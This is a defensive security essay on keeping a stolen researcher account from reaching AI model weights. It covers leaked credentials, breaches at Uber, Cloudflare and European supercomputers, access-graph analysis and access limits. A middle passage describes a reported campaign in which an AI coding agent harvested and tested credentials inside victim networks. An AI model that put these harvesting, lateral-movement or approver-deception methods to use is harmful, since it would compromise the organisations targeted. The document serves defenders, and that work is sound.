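Even if a researcher's stolen account can't open any important checkpoint, either directly or through a job, the thief can use it to search chat, wikis, tickets and shared drives for credentials that belong to other identities.

The experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted rated exposed credentials as a feasible route even for amateurs, because the route relies mainly on defenders' mistakes.

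### How keys end up in documents

Suppose a researcher's evaluation fails at 11 pm because her job can't read a storage bucket. The engineer on call could add her to the right group, but that needs a manager's approval, so he posts a service account's key in the team's chat channel. The job runs, they both forget about the message, and two years later anyone in the channel can still find it.

People put keys in setup guides so that new colleagues don't have to ask for them, and expose keys in tickets by pasting whole error logs without reading them. Scripts that run overnight have to log in unattended, and the quickest way to set that up is to write the password into the script.

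The security industry calls all such credentials secrets, and GitGuardian sells software that finds them. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) reports that 28% of the incidents the company recorded in 2025 began entirely outside code repositories, in tools such as Slack (chat), Jira (tickets) and Confluence (wiki pages). The Hacker News (2026) reports that GitGuardian rated 56.7% of the secrets in these tools as critical. GitGuardian also found at least one secret in 32.2% of internal code repositories, compared with 5.6% of public ones, so people may be less careful when they expect only colleagues to look. The company has an interest in large figures, and none of these shows how many working keys a typical wiki contains.

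Old credentials often still work. When GitGuardian retested credentials that it had confirmed as valid in 2022, more than 64% still worked in January 2026. Those had leaked in public code, where outsiders could find them and warn the owner, so a key in an internal wiki might stay valid even longer.

### Uber: an administrator's login in a script

The attacker who broke into Uber in September 2022 started with a contractor's account. Uber's *Security update* (2022) says he probably bought the password from criminals after malware on the contractor's personal device exposed it. He tried to log in repeatedly, sending the contractor an approval request each time, until the contractor accepted one.

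From there he got into several other employees' accounts, which gave him elevated permissions on tools including Slack and Google's office software. Cybersecurity Dive noted that Uber didn't explain how he moved from the first account to the others. He probably used an administrator's credentials that, according to KPMG's *Lessons to learn from the Uber security breach* (2022), were in scripts on an internal network share, a folder that many of the company's computers can open. KPMG says those credentials opened Uber's accounts at Amazon's and Google's cloud services, its single sign-on system, and a console its security team used to respond to incidents.

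Uber's statement doesn't mention the scripts, and KPMG was writing less than two weeks after the attack, when the attacker's screenshots were circulating widely online. If KPMG is right, though, anyone who could read that folder could act as an administrator.

Uber found no sign that the attacker had reached the production systems behind its apps or the databases of sensitive customer information, although its investigation was still under way. The attacker did download some Slack messages and information from a tool for managing invoices.

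### Cloudflare: four credentials out of thousands

In October 2023 an intruder broke into Okta, a company that provides login services, and obtained a set of Cloudflare's credentials. Cloudflare meant to replace all of them. It missed four, out of thousands, because its staff believed that nobody was using them. Prince, Graham-Cumming and Bourzikas, in *Thanksgiving 2023 security incident*, describe what each one opened:

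| Credential | What it opened |
|---|---|
| Access token for an outside support tool | Remote access to Cloudflare's wiki and ticket system |
| Service account for an outside planning tool | Administrator rights in the ticket system |
| Service account for the code-hosting system | Source code |
| Service account at Amazon Web Services | An app marketplace with no connection to customer data or Cloudflare's main network |

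Cloudflare's security keys had stopped the 2022 phishing attack, but they couldn't protect these credentials, which were used by programs. On 15 November the intruder used the first two credentials to enter the wiki and the ticket system, and searched for words such as "secret" and "token".

The intruder was selective, opening 202 of 194,100 wiki pages and 36 of about two million tickets. Some of those tickets covered replacing secrets and Cloudflare's response to the Okta breach, so the intruder could read about the clean-up that should have cancelled the credentials they were using. The intruder later viewed 120 of 11,904 code repositories and copied 76 of them to the server that ran the wiki. Most of the 76 concerned backups, remote access, the login system or how Cloudflare managed its network.

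An alarm based on volume would probably have missed the intruder's reading, because many employees open 202 wiki pages in a fortnight. The alert came on 23 November, eight days after the reading began, when the intruder added one of the stolen service accounts to a group of administrators. LastPass's alerts had also followed attempts to gain permissions. Cloudflare's security team disabled the service account within 35 minutes of the alert. 48 minutes later, the team found a second account, which the intruder had created a week earlier to look like an ordinary employee's.

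The intruder doesn't seem to have found another working credential. Prince and colleagues report no evidence of access to Cloudflare's customer databases, main network or AI models, and an outside security firm agreed on how far the intruder got. They believe the attacker worked for a government, which makes this fairly good evidence for keeping internal documents and production systems well apart. Cleaning up after the mistake still occupied much of Cloudflare's technical staff from 27 November to 5 January, as they replaced more than 5,000 production credentials and examined 4,893 systems.

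### European supercomputers: keys that led from one centre to the next

In May 2020 several European supercomputing centres shut down after intruders got in with researchers' SSH credentials. ZDNet's *Supercomputers hacked across Europe to mine cryptocurrency* (2020) lists incidents in the UK, Germany and Switzerland.

Davenport (2026), who led the response at the University of Bath, explains in *An Attack on the Nation's Supercomputers* why the stolen credentials worked on so many machines. Researchers usually start on their own university's cluster and move up to regional and national machines, keeping accounts on as many as they can. SSH keys save them from typing a password for each one. A researcher can encrypt her private key with a passphrase or leave the passphrase blank, and the administrators of the machine she logs in to can't tell which she did.

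Her account normally holds, alongside the key, a list of the machines she has connected to, and often a settings file with the username and key for each. Davenport describes these two files as exactly what an attacker hopes to find. An intruder who gets into her account at one centre may therefore find everything needed to enter the next.

EGI (2020), a federation of European research data centres, saw no evidence that the attacks had affected its own members' centres. Its security team analysed the attacks and, as quoted in Infosecurity Magazine, described an attacker "hopping from one victim to another using compromised SSH credentials." At Bath, staff found on 12 May that one account involved in the attack could also log in to their 400-user cluster. By the next afternoon they believed the intruder was inside, and they took the cluster offline until 22 May.

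The press attributed the attacks to cryptocurrency mining, but Davenport and others suspected that the mining was camouflage. Duo's *Supercomputer sites still struggling after attacks* describes what looked like two sets of attacks, one of which installed only a backdoor. The intruders also gained administrator rights through a flaw that Davenport says nobody outside classified work has yet identified, so it is hard to say how far they would have got with the keys alone.

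An AI company with several clusters can easily end up with the same arrangement. If a researcher keeps her private key in her folder on a small, loosely guarded cluster, anyone with administrator rights there can copy it and try it on the cluster that holds the important checkpoints. Keeping the key in hardware attached to her laptop prevents the copying. An intruder on the small cluster might still misuse a connection she has left open, so she shouldn't log in to the sensitive cluster through the small one.

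### OpenAI's forum and the exposure of research methods

Internal documents can be worth stealing even if they contain no credentials. In July 2024 the New York Times reported that a hacker had got into an online forum where OpenAI's employees discussed their work and taken details about the design of the company's technology. According to *OpenAI Secrets Stolen in 2023 After Internal Forum Was Hacked* (Jackson, 2024), the hacker didn't get into the systems where OpenAI houses and builds its AI. The company told its staff and board about the breach in April 2023 but didn't tell the public.

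Fox Business' *Hacker accessed OpenAI's internal AI details in 2023 breach* attributes the story to two people familiar with the incident, and OpenAI doesn't seem to have published its own account. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the forum contained no useful credentials or the hacker never tried any, so the case is weak evidence that a chat account gives an attacker no further access.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues treat research methods as harder to protect than weights. A company can gather its weights on a few servers and watch for large transfers, but its methods are spread across code, documents, messages and people's memories, and the valuable ones may take few words to describe. Participants in RAND's workshop thought an idea as important as the attention mechanism, which most current language models use, could leak through an overheard phone call. Limits on a job's output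 do little to protect methods, because a full description of a training method might fit in a few kilobytes.

Stolen weights give the thief a working model immediately. A stolen method can improve every model the thief trains afterwards, but using it takes enough computing power, data and skilled engineers. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that a thief without these could sell the method to someone who has them.

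The wiki may also describe in full the architecture that a thief needs to know to run a stolen checkpoint, and the thief can learn from the weights some of the methods that produced them.

### AI agents that collect and test credentials

The Cloudflare intruder read about 0.1% of the wiki, so a forgotten key on an obscure page had a good chance of going unread. AI agents are making it less likely that an intruder will miss such a key.

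Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a group that used Claude Code to target about 30 organisations and got into a handful of them. Anthropic believes the Chinese state sponsored the group, and estimates that the AI did 80 to 90% of the tactical work.

After a human operator approved this stage, Claude queried internal services and extracted authentication certificates from configuration files. It then tried the credentials on databases, logging systems and other internal services, and recorded which ones each credential opened. People reviewed the results and decided whether to enter the most sensitive systems. Claude was in effect working out what each stolen identity could reach, a task that took most companies in Permiso's survey hours or days for their own accounts.

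The operation made several requests a second at its peak. At three pages a second, an agent could read all 194,100 pages of Cloudflare's wiki in 18 hours. Reading that many pages is easier to detect than reading 202, but only if somebody has set up an alert for it.

Claude sometimes reported obtaining credentials that didn't work, so the operators had to check its results. Anthropic considers this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks, but it was describing models from 2025, and newer ones may be more accurate.

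Testing every credential on every system is risky for the attacker because it tends to leave a record of failed logins. Defenders can increase the risk by planting decoy keys in a few documents. A decoy opens nothing and raises an alarm when anyone tries it. An agent that tests whatever it finds is quite likely to try one, whereas a careful person might not.

### Searching the company's own documents

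A company should run its search for exposed secrets from an account with an ordinary researcher's permissions. An administrator would also find secrets in documents that no researcher can open, and would waste time on those first. The search should cover chat, wiki, tickets, shared drives, notebooks and code, including attachments and old versions, because a password deleted from a wiki page usually stays in the page's history. Cloudflare deleted every recording of browser traffic from its wiki. People upload these recordings to get help with technical problems, and some contain session tokens.

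Scanning software recognises many keys by their format, but 44.6% of the secrets that GitGuardian found in public code in 2025 were generic, such as plain passwords, which software can't match to a particular service. Someone also has to search by hand for the names of the company's clusters and storage systems and read the results, because scanners won't recognise a message telling a colleague to use the old password with a 7 on the end.

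The researcher's AI tools need checking too. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that internal assistants with broad access may show people material they couldn't open themselves. The simplest test is to ask the assistant for the checkpoints' location and the credentials that open them.

Someone should record which identity each secret found belongs to and what it opens. Credentials that can read checkpoints, submit jobs, issue tokens or change access lists should be dealt with first. Dealing only with secrets that a scanner has confirmed as working is a mistake, because the scanner can't test a password if it doesn't know which internal system accepts it. GitGuardian calculates that companies that deal only with confirmed secrets miss 46% of their critical ones.

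### Replacing what turns up

Cancelling a key makes every copy useless at once, but deleting a message that contains the key doesn't make it safe, because other copies usually exist. GitGuardian examined secrets that malware had collected from 6,943 machines and found that each working secret appeared in about eight places on the same machine.

Companies put off replacing keys because they don't know what will break. The nightly backup may use the same key as an old script. If there is no sign of theft, the company can issue a new key, switch the known programs to it, and check the logs for anything still using the old one before cancelling it. After a break-in, the company has to cancel the old key immediately, and some jobs will fail.

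Cloudflare did not replace four of the stolen credentials because people thought they were unused. Companies should cancel credentials that seem unused, because either nothing will break or they will soon learn what the credential was for. Even if "thousands" means only 2,000, Cloudflare replaced 99.8% of the stolen credentials, so a high completion rate does not mean a company is safe. Someone should try every old credential afterwards to confirm that it no longer works.

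Atlassian, which makes the wiki and ticket software that Cloudflare uses, advises customers to replace credentials regularly and to make this a priority after a large breach at another company. Staff also have to be told about an incident, and during the supercomputer attacks the University of Bath discovered that its mail system was classifying those emails as spam.

### Credentials that expire

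A company that replaces one permanent key with another will have to repeat the search next year. It is better to issue credentials on request and let them expire within, say, an hour. A job can prove to the login service which project it belongs to, receive a token for that project's storage, and renew the token automatically while the job runs. Nobody has to see the token, and if someone pastes it into a chat channel, it will be useless by the next morning.

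Short credential lifetimes help mainly by making the keys in old documents useless. A thief with a researcher's live session can still request new credentials in her name.

Some outside services accept only permanent keys. Those belong in a secrets manager, which encrypts keys and records who fetches them. Each person or program should be able to fetch only the keys it needs. Otherwise, an intruder could export everything at once, as happened with the LastPass engineer's vault.

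### Narrowing what everyone can read

Restricting access to the wiki and chat channels makes research harder. New researchers learn by reading them, and a team that can't see an earlier failed experiment may repeat it.

The company can start by restricting documents that few researchers need, such as security tickets, incident reports, and instructions for running the login system, the backups and the checkpoint store. The intruder at Cloudflare sought much the same material. Restricting it would disrupt research far less than hiding experimental results would. The company can also move old project folders to an archive whose owner grants access on request.

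Research methods are harder to protect, because researchers need them. At the second of their five levels, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend an informal rule that teams share sensitive research only with those who need it. The third level adds formal sensitivity labels and separate compartments with technical access controls. They expect the third level to noticeably disrupt daily work, and their experts disagreed about whether the security benefits justify this kind of disruption. A company can protect its weights without settling that question, since it can choose a stricter level for weights than for methods.

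Compartments also offer the least protection when a thief steals the most useful accounts. A senior researcher who combines ideas from several teams needs access to all their documents, so whoever steals her login can read them too.

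## Calculating the reach of one account

The access inventory, the review of job accounts and the search for exposed secrets each produce a list, and the company has to combine all three to see how far one account reaches. A researcher who can't open any important checkpoint directly may be able to find a key in the wiki, use it to submit jobs as somebody else, and read a checkpoint through the service account those jobs run under. A thief with the researcher's credentials could follow the same steps, and no single list would show them all.

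### Drawing the access graph

The usual way to join them is with a graph, a set of points (nodes) with arrows (edges) between them. In an access graph, the nodes are identities, machines and checkpoints. An edge from one node to another means that whoever controls the first can control or read the second. Groups and roles are nodes too, because joining a group or taking on a role grants its permissions.

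For a researcher who evaluates models, one edge runs from her laptop to her account, because malware on the laptop can use her session. Another runs from her account to the service account her jobs run under, and the service account has an edge to each checkpoint it can read. Her account also has an edge to the backup system's account if the wiki contains a working key to it.

To find what the researcher's account reaches, a program marks the account, then marks every node that an edge leads to from a marked node, and repeats the second step until it finds no new nodes. The account's reach is the set of marked checkpoints.

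*TAC* (Hu and Khurshid, 2023) traces permissions through Amazon's cloud in much the same way. Its main example comes from the 2019 breach at the bank Capital One, which exposed more than 100 million customer records. The attacker controlled a machine whose role couldn't read the stolen data but could switch to a second role that could. An auditor who checked only the first role's access to storage would have found nothing wrong.

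The edges come from several systems, including the cloud provider, the scheduler and the login service. *Coding Agents Aren't Enough!* (2026), which covers the questions cloud-security analysts ask, points out that the most important connections are often the hardest to see from any single system.

Some access requires several things at once. LastPass's backups needed three keys, so drawing a separate edge from each key to the backups would wrongly imply that any one key was enough. *Scalable Privilege Analysis for Multi-Cloud Big Data Platforms* (2025) uses a hypergraph, in which one edge can join more than two nodes, for permissions that depend on the user, the resource and the policy together. In an ordinary graph, a company can add a node that counts as reached only when the thief holds all three keys.

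### Expected loss: three models, three routes

A list of reachable checkpoints gives an old experimental model the same weight as the company's best one. Expected loss corrects for this. Each checkpoint gets a value, meaning how bad it would be to lose it, and a probability that a thief who has the account will get that far:

Expected loss = the sum, over all checkpoints, of value × probability

The probability is conditional on a thief having already stolen the account. The chance that a thief steals at least one of many accounts is separate, and it affects how many people should have access.

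Here is an invented example for one researcher's account:

| Checkpoint | Value | Route | Probability | Value × probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 10 | Direct read access | 1 | 10 |
| Model B | 60 | Submitting a job | 0.5 | 30 |
| Model C | 100 | Harvested credentials | 0.2 | 20 |
| Total | | | | 60 |

The company can now compare possible fixes by the expected loss that each would leave. The last column repeats the calculation with a harvesting probability of 0.4:

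| Change | Loss left if harvesting is 0.2 | Loss left if harvesting is 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 80 |
| Remove direct access to A | 50 | 70 |
| Close the job route to B | 30 | 50 |
| Cancel the credentials that lead to C | 40 | 40 |

Direct access to model A is the most certain route and the easiest to find in an audit, but removing it helps least, because A isn't worth much. Closing the job route is the best single fix at a harvesting probability of 0.2, but cancelling the credentials is better at 0.4.

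Both probabilities are guesses, and few security teams could justify choosing 0.2 over 0.4. The two fixes are equally good when the harvesting probability is 0.3, because 100 × 0.3 equals the 30 that the job route contributes. The team therefore only has to decide whether that probability is above or below 0.3. If it can't tell, it can do the cheaper fix first, or both.

Checking can replace some of the guesses. The 0.5 for model B may only mean that nobody is sure whether the job's service account can read it. Someone can check that in an afternoon, and B's share of the expected loss will then be close to either 0 or 60. The 0.2 for model C might combine a 0.4 chance that the thief finds a certain key with a 0.5 chance that the key still works. If a test shows the key works, the probability rises to 0.4, which changes the order of the fixes.

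The time each fix takes also matters. Removing a read permission that nobody uses may take ten minutes, while separating service accounts may take weeks. It therefore makes sense to remove the direct access to A first, even though that saves only 10.

An average over the whole company can't replace this calculation. *Measuring Ransomware Lateral Movement Susceptibility via Privilege-Weighted Adjacency Matrix Exponentiation* (2025) defines such an average, the share of a network that an attacker could expect to compromise from a typical starting point. Suppose that 999 out of 1,000 machines lead nowhere and one leads to all the others. The average is only about 0.2%, but a thief who starts from that one machine can reach the whole network.

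### When two routes lead to the same model

Suppose the researcher's jobs can also reach model C, with a probability of 0.5. If the two routes are independent, the chance that at least one works is 1 − (0.5 × 0.8), or 0.6. If harvesting works only when the job route also works, the chance is 0.5. Adding the two probabilities gives an upper limit of 0.7, because the sum counts cases where both routes work twice. The expected loss from model C is therefore between 50 and 70.

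Taipale and Lainio (2026), in *Optimizing Credential Blast Radius Through Trust Boundaries and Delegation*, study the same problem in services that issue credentials to one another. They use the simple sum to search for a good design because it is easy to calculate and never understates the expected loss. The sum is also nearly right when the probabilities are small. When the probabilities are large or the events are strongly related, they recommend recalculating with an explicit model of how the events depend on each other. A probability of 0.5 is large enough to need this.

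Overlap also changes how much a fix lowers the expected loss. With independent routes, cancelling the credentials lowers the expected loss from C by 10, from 60 to 50, instead of by 20 as in the first example. If the researcher could read C directly, cancelling the credentials would not lower the loss until someone removed that direct access. The company has to recalculate after each change, because the second-best fix on the original list may no longer be worth doing.

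### Heat-ray and the identity snowball

Much of this method comes from *Heat-ray* (Dunagan, Zheng and Simon, 2009), which introduced the term "identity snowball attack". An attacker takes over one computer and uses the identities of the people logged in there to take over other computers. The people logged in on those computers give the attacker more identities to use. The attack works because a computer keeps a ticket after login that lets it act for the user, much as a browser keeps a session cookie.

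The graph's nodes were machines, accounts and security groups. Its edges ran from each machine to the accounts that had logged in on it, from each account to its groups, and from accounts and groups to the machines they could administer.

A graph of this kind for one large organisation, built from 8.5 days of data from March 2007, had 197,631 machines, 91,563 accounts, 62,725 groups and about 4.5 million edges. Of 1,000 randomly chosen machines that somebody had logged in to, 981 gave an attacker a path to more than 1,000 other machines.

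Nobody could review 4.5 million edges by hand. Heat-ray, the system they built, works in rounds:

1. It looks for a small set of edges whose removal would split the graph into two large parts.
2. It shows an administrator about 900 proposed changes, each covering one edge or a group of related edges.
3. The administrator accepts the changes that wouldn't stop people from doing their jobs.
4. A machine-learning program uses those answers to estimate which other edges people need, and the next round avoids proposing them.

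The first round led to 78 changes, such as removing administrator rights from groups with thousands of members. These reduced the number of dangerous starting machines from 981 to 453. After ten rounds, 41 remained, a fall of 96%. The whole process took less than three hours, most of it spent examining proposals.

Dunagan and colleagues also tried two simpler rules, allowing each one 3,000 proposals, the number that Heat-ray had made of the same kind:

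| Method | Machines, out of 1,000, that still led to more than 1,000 others |
|---|---|
| No changes | 981 |
| Let each powerful account log in on only one machine | 776 |
| Remove administrator rights from 167 large, powerful groups | 503 |
| Both of these rules | 240 |
| Ten rounds of Heat-ray | 41 |

This is good evidence for following whole paths, since the simpler rules target what an auditor would probably look at first. The 96% is weaker evidence about real attacks. The researchers measured it on the graph and judged the proposals themselves, using guidelines developed with the organisation's administrators. They studied only one organisation in detail because the data shows how to break into it. A machine that still led to 900 others counted as a success, but a thief who wants model weights may need to reach only one checkpoint.

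Only 1,745 of 9,000 proposed changes, about one in five, were acceptable, even with a program learning from the answers. An AI company should expect a similar result, because many edges in its graph will be permissions that researchers use every day.

### Choosing which edges to remove

Heat-ray's designers wanted to protect every desktop, so they didn't single out particular targets. An AI company knows which checkpoints it most wants to protect, so its problem is closer to one that researchers later studied in Active Directory, Microsoft's system for managing accounts and permissions on Windows networks. The target there is usually the most powerful administrator account. *Practical Fixed-Parameter Algorithms for Defending Active Directory Style Attack Graphs* (2021) notes that the attacker often starts from a phishing victim's account.

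*Scalable Edge Blocking Algorithms for Defending Active Directory Style Attack Graphs* (2022) explains that finding the best set of edges to remove is NP-hard in one version of the problem, which means no known method is fast on every large graph. The paper gets around this by using the special structure of Active Directory graphs.

A company studying one account and a few dozen checkpoints can remove each edge in turn from a copy of the graph and recalculate the expected loss. Testing edges one at a time misses changes that work only in combination. If two service accounts can both read model B, and the researcher's jobs can use either, removing only one of them may seem useless. Testing pairs of removals is worthwhile for the most valuable models.

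About 70% of users in the networks surveyed for a 2025 report had at least one path to the most sensitive accounts and systems, according to *Practical Graph Optimisation and AI-Driven Models for Active Directory Security Hardening* (Ngo, 2026).

### Missing edges

If an edge is missing from the graph, the expected loss will be too low, and nothing in the result will show it. Hu and Khurshid looked for the ways in which one identity in Amazon's cloud can gain another's permissions. They reviewed more than 14,000 operations and found five kinds:

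- asking the access system for more permissions
- getting another identity to request them
- joining a group or taking on a role that has them
- running code under an identity that has them
- creating or resetting that identity's credentials

Hu and Khurshid then compared four existing detection methods. None fully covered any of the five kinds, and one omitted code execution, so its graph would have no edges for the job route. They report that their own system found every case the others missed. They built the main benchmark themselves, with a language model's help, but also tested real company configurations.

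Even a complete graph of cloud permissions leaves out a password in a chat message or a notebook that anyone can open. The company has to search for these itself and add them to the graph as edges. One way to find gaps is to check the graph against a few accounts whose access people know well. If a researcher opened model B yesterday and the graph has no path from her account to B, an edge is missing.

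### Groups that hide a path

Suppose the company removes the researcher's personal permission to read model A and lowers her recorded expected loss from 60 to 50. Her actual expected loss is still 60, because she belongs to a project group that belongs to a department group, and the department group can read A.

Group memberships made up 82% of the edges in the Heat-ray data, but only 2.4% of the 3,000 largest groups had administrator rights on any machine. The dangerous groups had both many members and powerful permissions, so size alone was a poor way to find them.

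*Scoring Azure permissions with metric spaces* (2025) measures how widely an identity's data access spreads across Microsoft's cloud, including through permissions inherited from groups. The measure treats everything within a subscription (a billing and administrative unit) as one place, so it would be of little help to a company that keeps all its checkpoints in one subscription.

The graph also needs an edge from the account to any group it can add members to.

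### Graphs that age within days

Permissions change whenever someone joins a project, and login sessions change by the hour. Ngo gives the example of an administrator who regularly uses one computer and occasionally logs in on another. A graph drawn on an ordinary day shows the administrator logged in only on the first computer. An attacker who already controls the second can wait for the administrator to log in there. Ngo found that the best defence for a single snapshot performed poorly as the graph changed.

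Service accounts' permissions can change too. Parisel (2026), in *Privilege Risk Evolution for Non-Human Identities*, tracked about 31,000 service accounts and similar identities at one Microsoft cloud customer, using about 100 snapshots over roughly a year. In one group, 132 of about 1,200 identities cycled repeatedly through different sets of permissions. An audit might find such an account with read-only access shortly before it regains full control. Parisel recommends scoring such accounts by the most powerful permissions in their cycle. Most groups in the study showed no such cycling. The study covers only one customer, so cycling may be more or less common at other companies.

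A simple precaution is to rebuild the graph every night and keep each edge for a few weeks after it was last seen. Dunagan and colleagues similarly ignored login times, assuming that people tend to log in to the same machines again. This can overstate the reach, because a thief can use an edge that exists on Monday and then one that exists on Thursday, but not in the opposite order unless the first edge comes back. Overstating the reach is usually better than understating it, though people will end up investigating some paths that no longer work.

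The company should keep the old graphs. If it discovers a theft three weeks late, investigators need to know what the account could reach at the time, and the current graph may be missing an edge that someone has since removed.

### False precision

The expected loss of 60 depends on guesses for three values and two probabilities. If the team is willing to say only that the job route has a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and harvesting between 0.1 and 0.4, the total is between 38 and 92. Closing the job route reduces the expected loss by 18 to 42, and cancelling the credentials reduces it by 10 to 40, so the team can't tell from the calculation which is better. Either is likely to reduce the loss more than removing direct access to A.

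More sophisticated mathematics doesn't solve this. In one of Taipale and Lainio's tests, dividing services into separate domains lowered the average expected impact by up to 36%. The test used measured network delays, but its risk values were invented, and they state that their model doesn't estimate the probability of a compromise. The 36% figure is useful for comparing designs under the same assumptions, but it is weak evidence of how much safer a real company would be.

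Fixes can also change the probabilities. If the company closes the job route, a thief who would have spent the week on jobs may spend it searching the wiki. The chance of harvesting a useful credential might then rise from 0.2 to 0.3, and the expected loss would be 40 instead of the predicted 30. Closing the route is still worthwhile, but it reduces the expected loss by less than the table shows.

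Expected loss also treats a 20% chance of losing model C as equal to the certain loss of something worth 20. A company may reasonably disagree, because it can't get a stolen model back, and preventing any number of smaller losses might not make up for losing its best one. It could give C a higher value, but a separate rule is simpler, such as allowing no known path to C from an ordinary researcher's account, however unlikely the path seems.

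## Limiting who can read weights, for how long and how much

Some paths to the weights have to stay open because people need the weights for their work. A company can still make a stolen account less useful to a thief. Four limits do most of this:

- fewer readers, so that most accounts can't open the weights at all
- just-in-time access, which a researcher requests for a stated purpose and which ends after a limited time
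- two-party authorisation, which means that a second person has to approve the request
- an egress limit, which caps how much data can leave a system in a given time

The calculations below use an invented company with 400 researchers and one model, whose weights take 2.1 terabytes.

### Fewer readers

If 300 of the 400 researchers can read the weights, a thief who steals one researcher's account at random gets read access 75% of the time. If only 20 can, the thief gets it 5% of the time.

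The company also needs to know how likely thieves are to steal at least one reader's account. Suppose each account has a 1% chance of being stolen per year, and one theft doesn't make another more or less likely. With 300 readers, the chance that every account stays safe is 0.99^300, or about 5%, so the chance of at least one theft is about 95%. With 20 readers, the chance of at least one theft is 18%, and the chance of at least two is 1.7%.

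A real thief who wants the weights is unlikely to choose victims at random and will look for people who can read them, as the LastPass attacker did in targeting one of its four key holders. Several credentials may also be stolen together, because attackers often try many people at once, as in the text-message campaign that tricked three Cloudflare employees. A flaw in the VPN, or in the software that manages the company's laptops, could expose everyone who can read the weights on the same day.

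The results for 20 readers depend heavily on these assumptions:

| Yearly chance of theft for each of the 20 readers | At least one stolen | At least two stolen |
|---|---|---|
| 1%, independent | 18% | 1.7% |
| 5%, independent, because thieves target readers | 64% | 26% |
| 10% in one year out of ten, when there is a large phishing campaign, and zero in other years | 8.8% | 6.1% |

In the last row, each reader's average risk is still 1% a year. The chance of losing at least one account is about half that in the first row, but the chance of losing two is more than three times as high, so requiring a second person's approval gives a company less protection.

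Letting fewer people read the weights helps even if thieves target those people. Twenty readers are as risky as 300 only if targeting raises each reader's yearly chance of having credentials stolen from 1% to about 14%. The company can also protect 20 people more carefully. At SL3, RAND recommends extensive screening every six months for employees with access to the weights, which means 40 screenings a year for 20 readers and 600 for 300.

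### The dispute over the low tens

RAND's experts disagreed about how far to cut the number of people who can read the weights. Some insisted that weights can't be secure without an aggressive cut, for example to the low tens. Others thought such a cut unnecessary, unfeasible or unjustified. RAND doesn't report either side's reasoning, but there is a reasonable case for each.

Every reader adds risk, which is the reason to cut their number deeply. In the independent example, the yearly chance of losing at least one reader's account is 63% with 100 readers, 39% with 50 and 18% with 20. But there is no threshold below which the weights become safe. Even with 20 readers, the company should expect to lose an account about every five years, so it needs the other limits too.

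The argument against cutting the access list to 20 researchers is that the other 280 will ask those 20 to run code for them whenever they need results from the weights. The 20 will then regularly run other people's code with their own permissions. A thief who holds a colleague's account could send them a malicious script, so the shorter list would not reduce the number of accounts that can reach the weights.

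At SL3, RAND recommends a different cap for each kind of access. Up to 100 people may run any code on the weights in an environment that limits output, although RAND also gives 50 as an example for this group. Up to 50 may work with the weights directly on an isolated network, and up to 20 may make copies. Each full copy needs approval from several people, including a senior executive such as the head of information security.

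At the invented company, an account stolen at random would have a 25% chance of belonging to the group of 100 and a 5% chance of belonging to the group of 20. The first figure is high, but most accounts in the larger group would let a thief take the weights out only slowly.

The experts may therefore have disagreed partly about what counts as access. A limit in the low tens seems right for people who can copy the files, since few jobs require copying them. It seems too strict for everyone who runs experiments on a model, as long as they can use the weights without copying them. RAND also expects restricted interfaces to considerably ease the conflict between security and productivity. The 90-day comparison of permissions with use shows whose access the company can remove first.

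### Access that expires

Suppose each of the 20 readers needs the weights for four hours a week. With standing access, their accounts can open the weights during all 168 hours. With just-in-time access, a thief who tries one of those accounts at a random moment can open the weights 2.4% of the time.

A patient thief does much better. CircleCI's intruder infected the laptop six days before copying the data, and a thief with that much time would probably be there when the researcher next used the weights. The thief could also request access in her name. If the system grants every request automatically, just-in-time access adds a step but doesn't stop the thief.

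The request still creates a chance to detect the thief. LastPass's alarms went off only when an intruder tried to gain new permissions. With just-in-time access, nobody has permission to read the weights in advance, so the thief has to ask for it. Requests will be common, so an alarm for every one would be useless. But the system can message the researcher's phone each time, and she will know if she didn't make the request.

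OpenAI built a service called AccessManager for this purpose. It sends each access request to approvers chosen under a policy, which can be stricter for some resources. People often ask for a broad role because they don't know which narrow one they need, so in 2024 OpenAI had GPT-4 suggest narrower roles, with a person checking the suggestions.

RAND's SL3 rule prohibits persistent access, but one of its examples is a permission that people renew periodically. If renewal takes one click every 90 days, the permission is little better than persistent access. For someone opening checkpoint files, access that expires within hours is safer. A six-week training run needs longer access, but the job's own service account can hold it until the run ends.

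### A second person's approval

Two-party authorisation is meant to prevent an attacker from reaching the weights with only one stolen account. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes a process in which an employee who needs the weights has to use a physical security key, give a reason, and get a second person's authorisation at the time of the request. The permission then expires automatically.

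A thief can get past this by stealing a second account. If only the 20 readers can approve each other's requests, the yearly chance that thieves steal two of their accounts is 1.7% in the example where thefts are independent, compared with 18% for stealing one. The risk is lower if each theft lasts only a few days, because the thief needs both accounts at the same time.

The benefit of a second approval depends on who can give it. Suppose the company cuts the readers to 20 but lets all 300 former readers approve requests, so that nobody has to wait. Thieves then have a 17% chance of stealing one reader's account and at least one other approver's, almost as high as with no second approval. The company should keep the list of approvers about as short as the list of readers and protect both groups equally well.

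A thief can also try to deceive the second person into approving the request. This is more likely to work than stealing a second account unless approvers refuse about nine out of ten false requests (18% × 0.1 is about 1.8%).

Few approvers will refuse that many if they see only a name and a sentence of explanation. A thief who has read the researcher's messages can write a convincing reason and answer questions in chat from her account. A better approver is someone who knows what she is working on and speaks to her in person or on a call before approving an unusual request.

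Neither check helps much if the thief has malware on the researcher's laptop and waits for her to make a genuine request for access. The approver rightly grants it, and the malware can use the access until it expires. An egress limit is the main protection in that case.

Requiring approval also doesn't protect the weights if people can reach them another way. At SL3, changes to sensitive code need two people's approval, and RAND warns against three ways of avoiding it: a feature that forces a change through, access to the files without the usual tools, and flaws that let people bypass the check. Similarly, an engineer with administrator rights on the storage machines may be able to read the weights without asking for approval.

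### How long it takes to copy a model

An egress limit doesn't stop a thief from reading the weights, but it can make copying them take much longer. The thief may not need the full 2.1 terabytes, so the table also covers the 4-bit version and a quarter of it:

| What the thief copies | At 1 gigabit per second | At 10 megabits per second | At 10 gigabytes a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full weights, 2.1 TB | 4.7 hours | 19 days | 210 days |
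| 4-bit version, 525 GB | 70 minutes | 4.9 days | 53 days |
| A quarter of the 4-bit version, 131 GB | 18 minutes | 29 hours | 13 days |

The egress limit and the time limit work best together, because the amount a thief can copy is the transfer speed multiplied by the length of access. At 1 gigabit per second, a thief with four hours of access can copy 1.8 terabytes, which is most of the model. At 10 megabits per second, the thief can copy 18 gigabytes in the same time.

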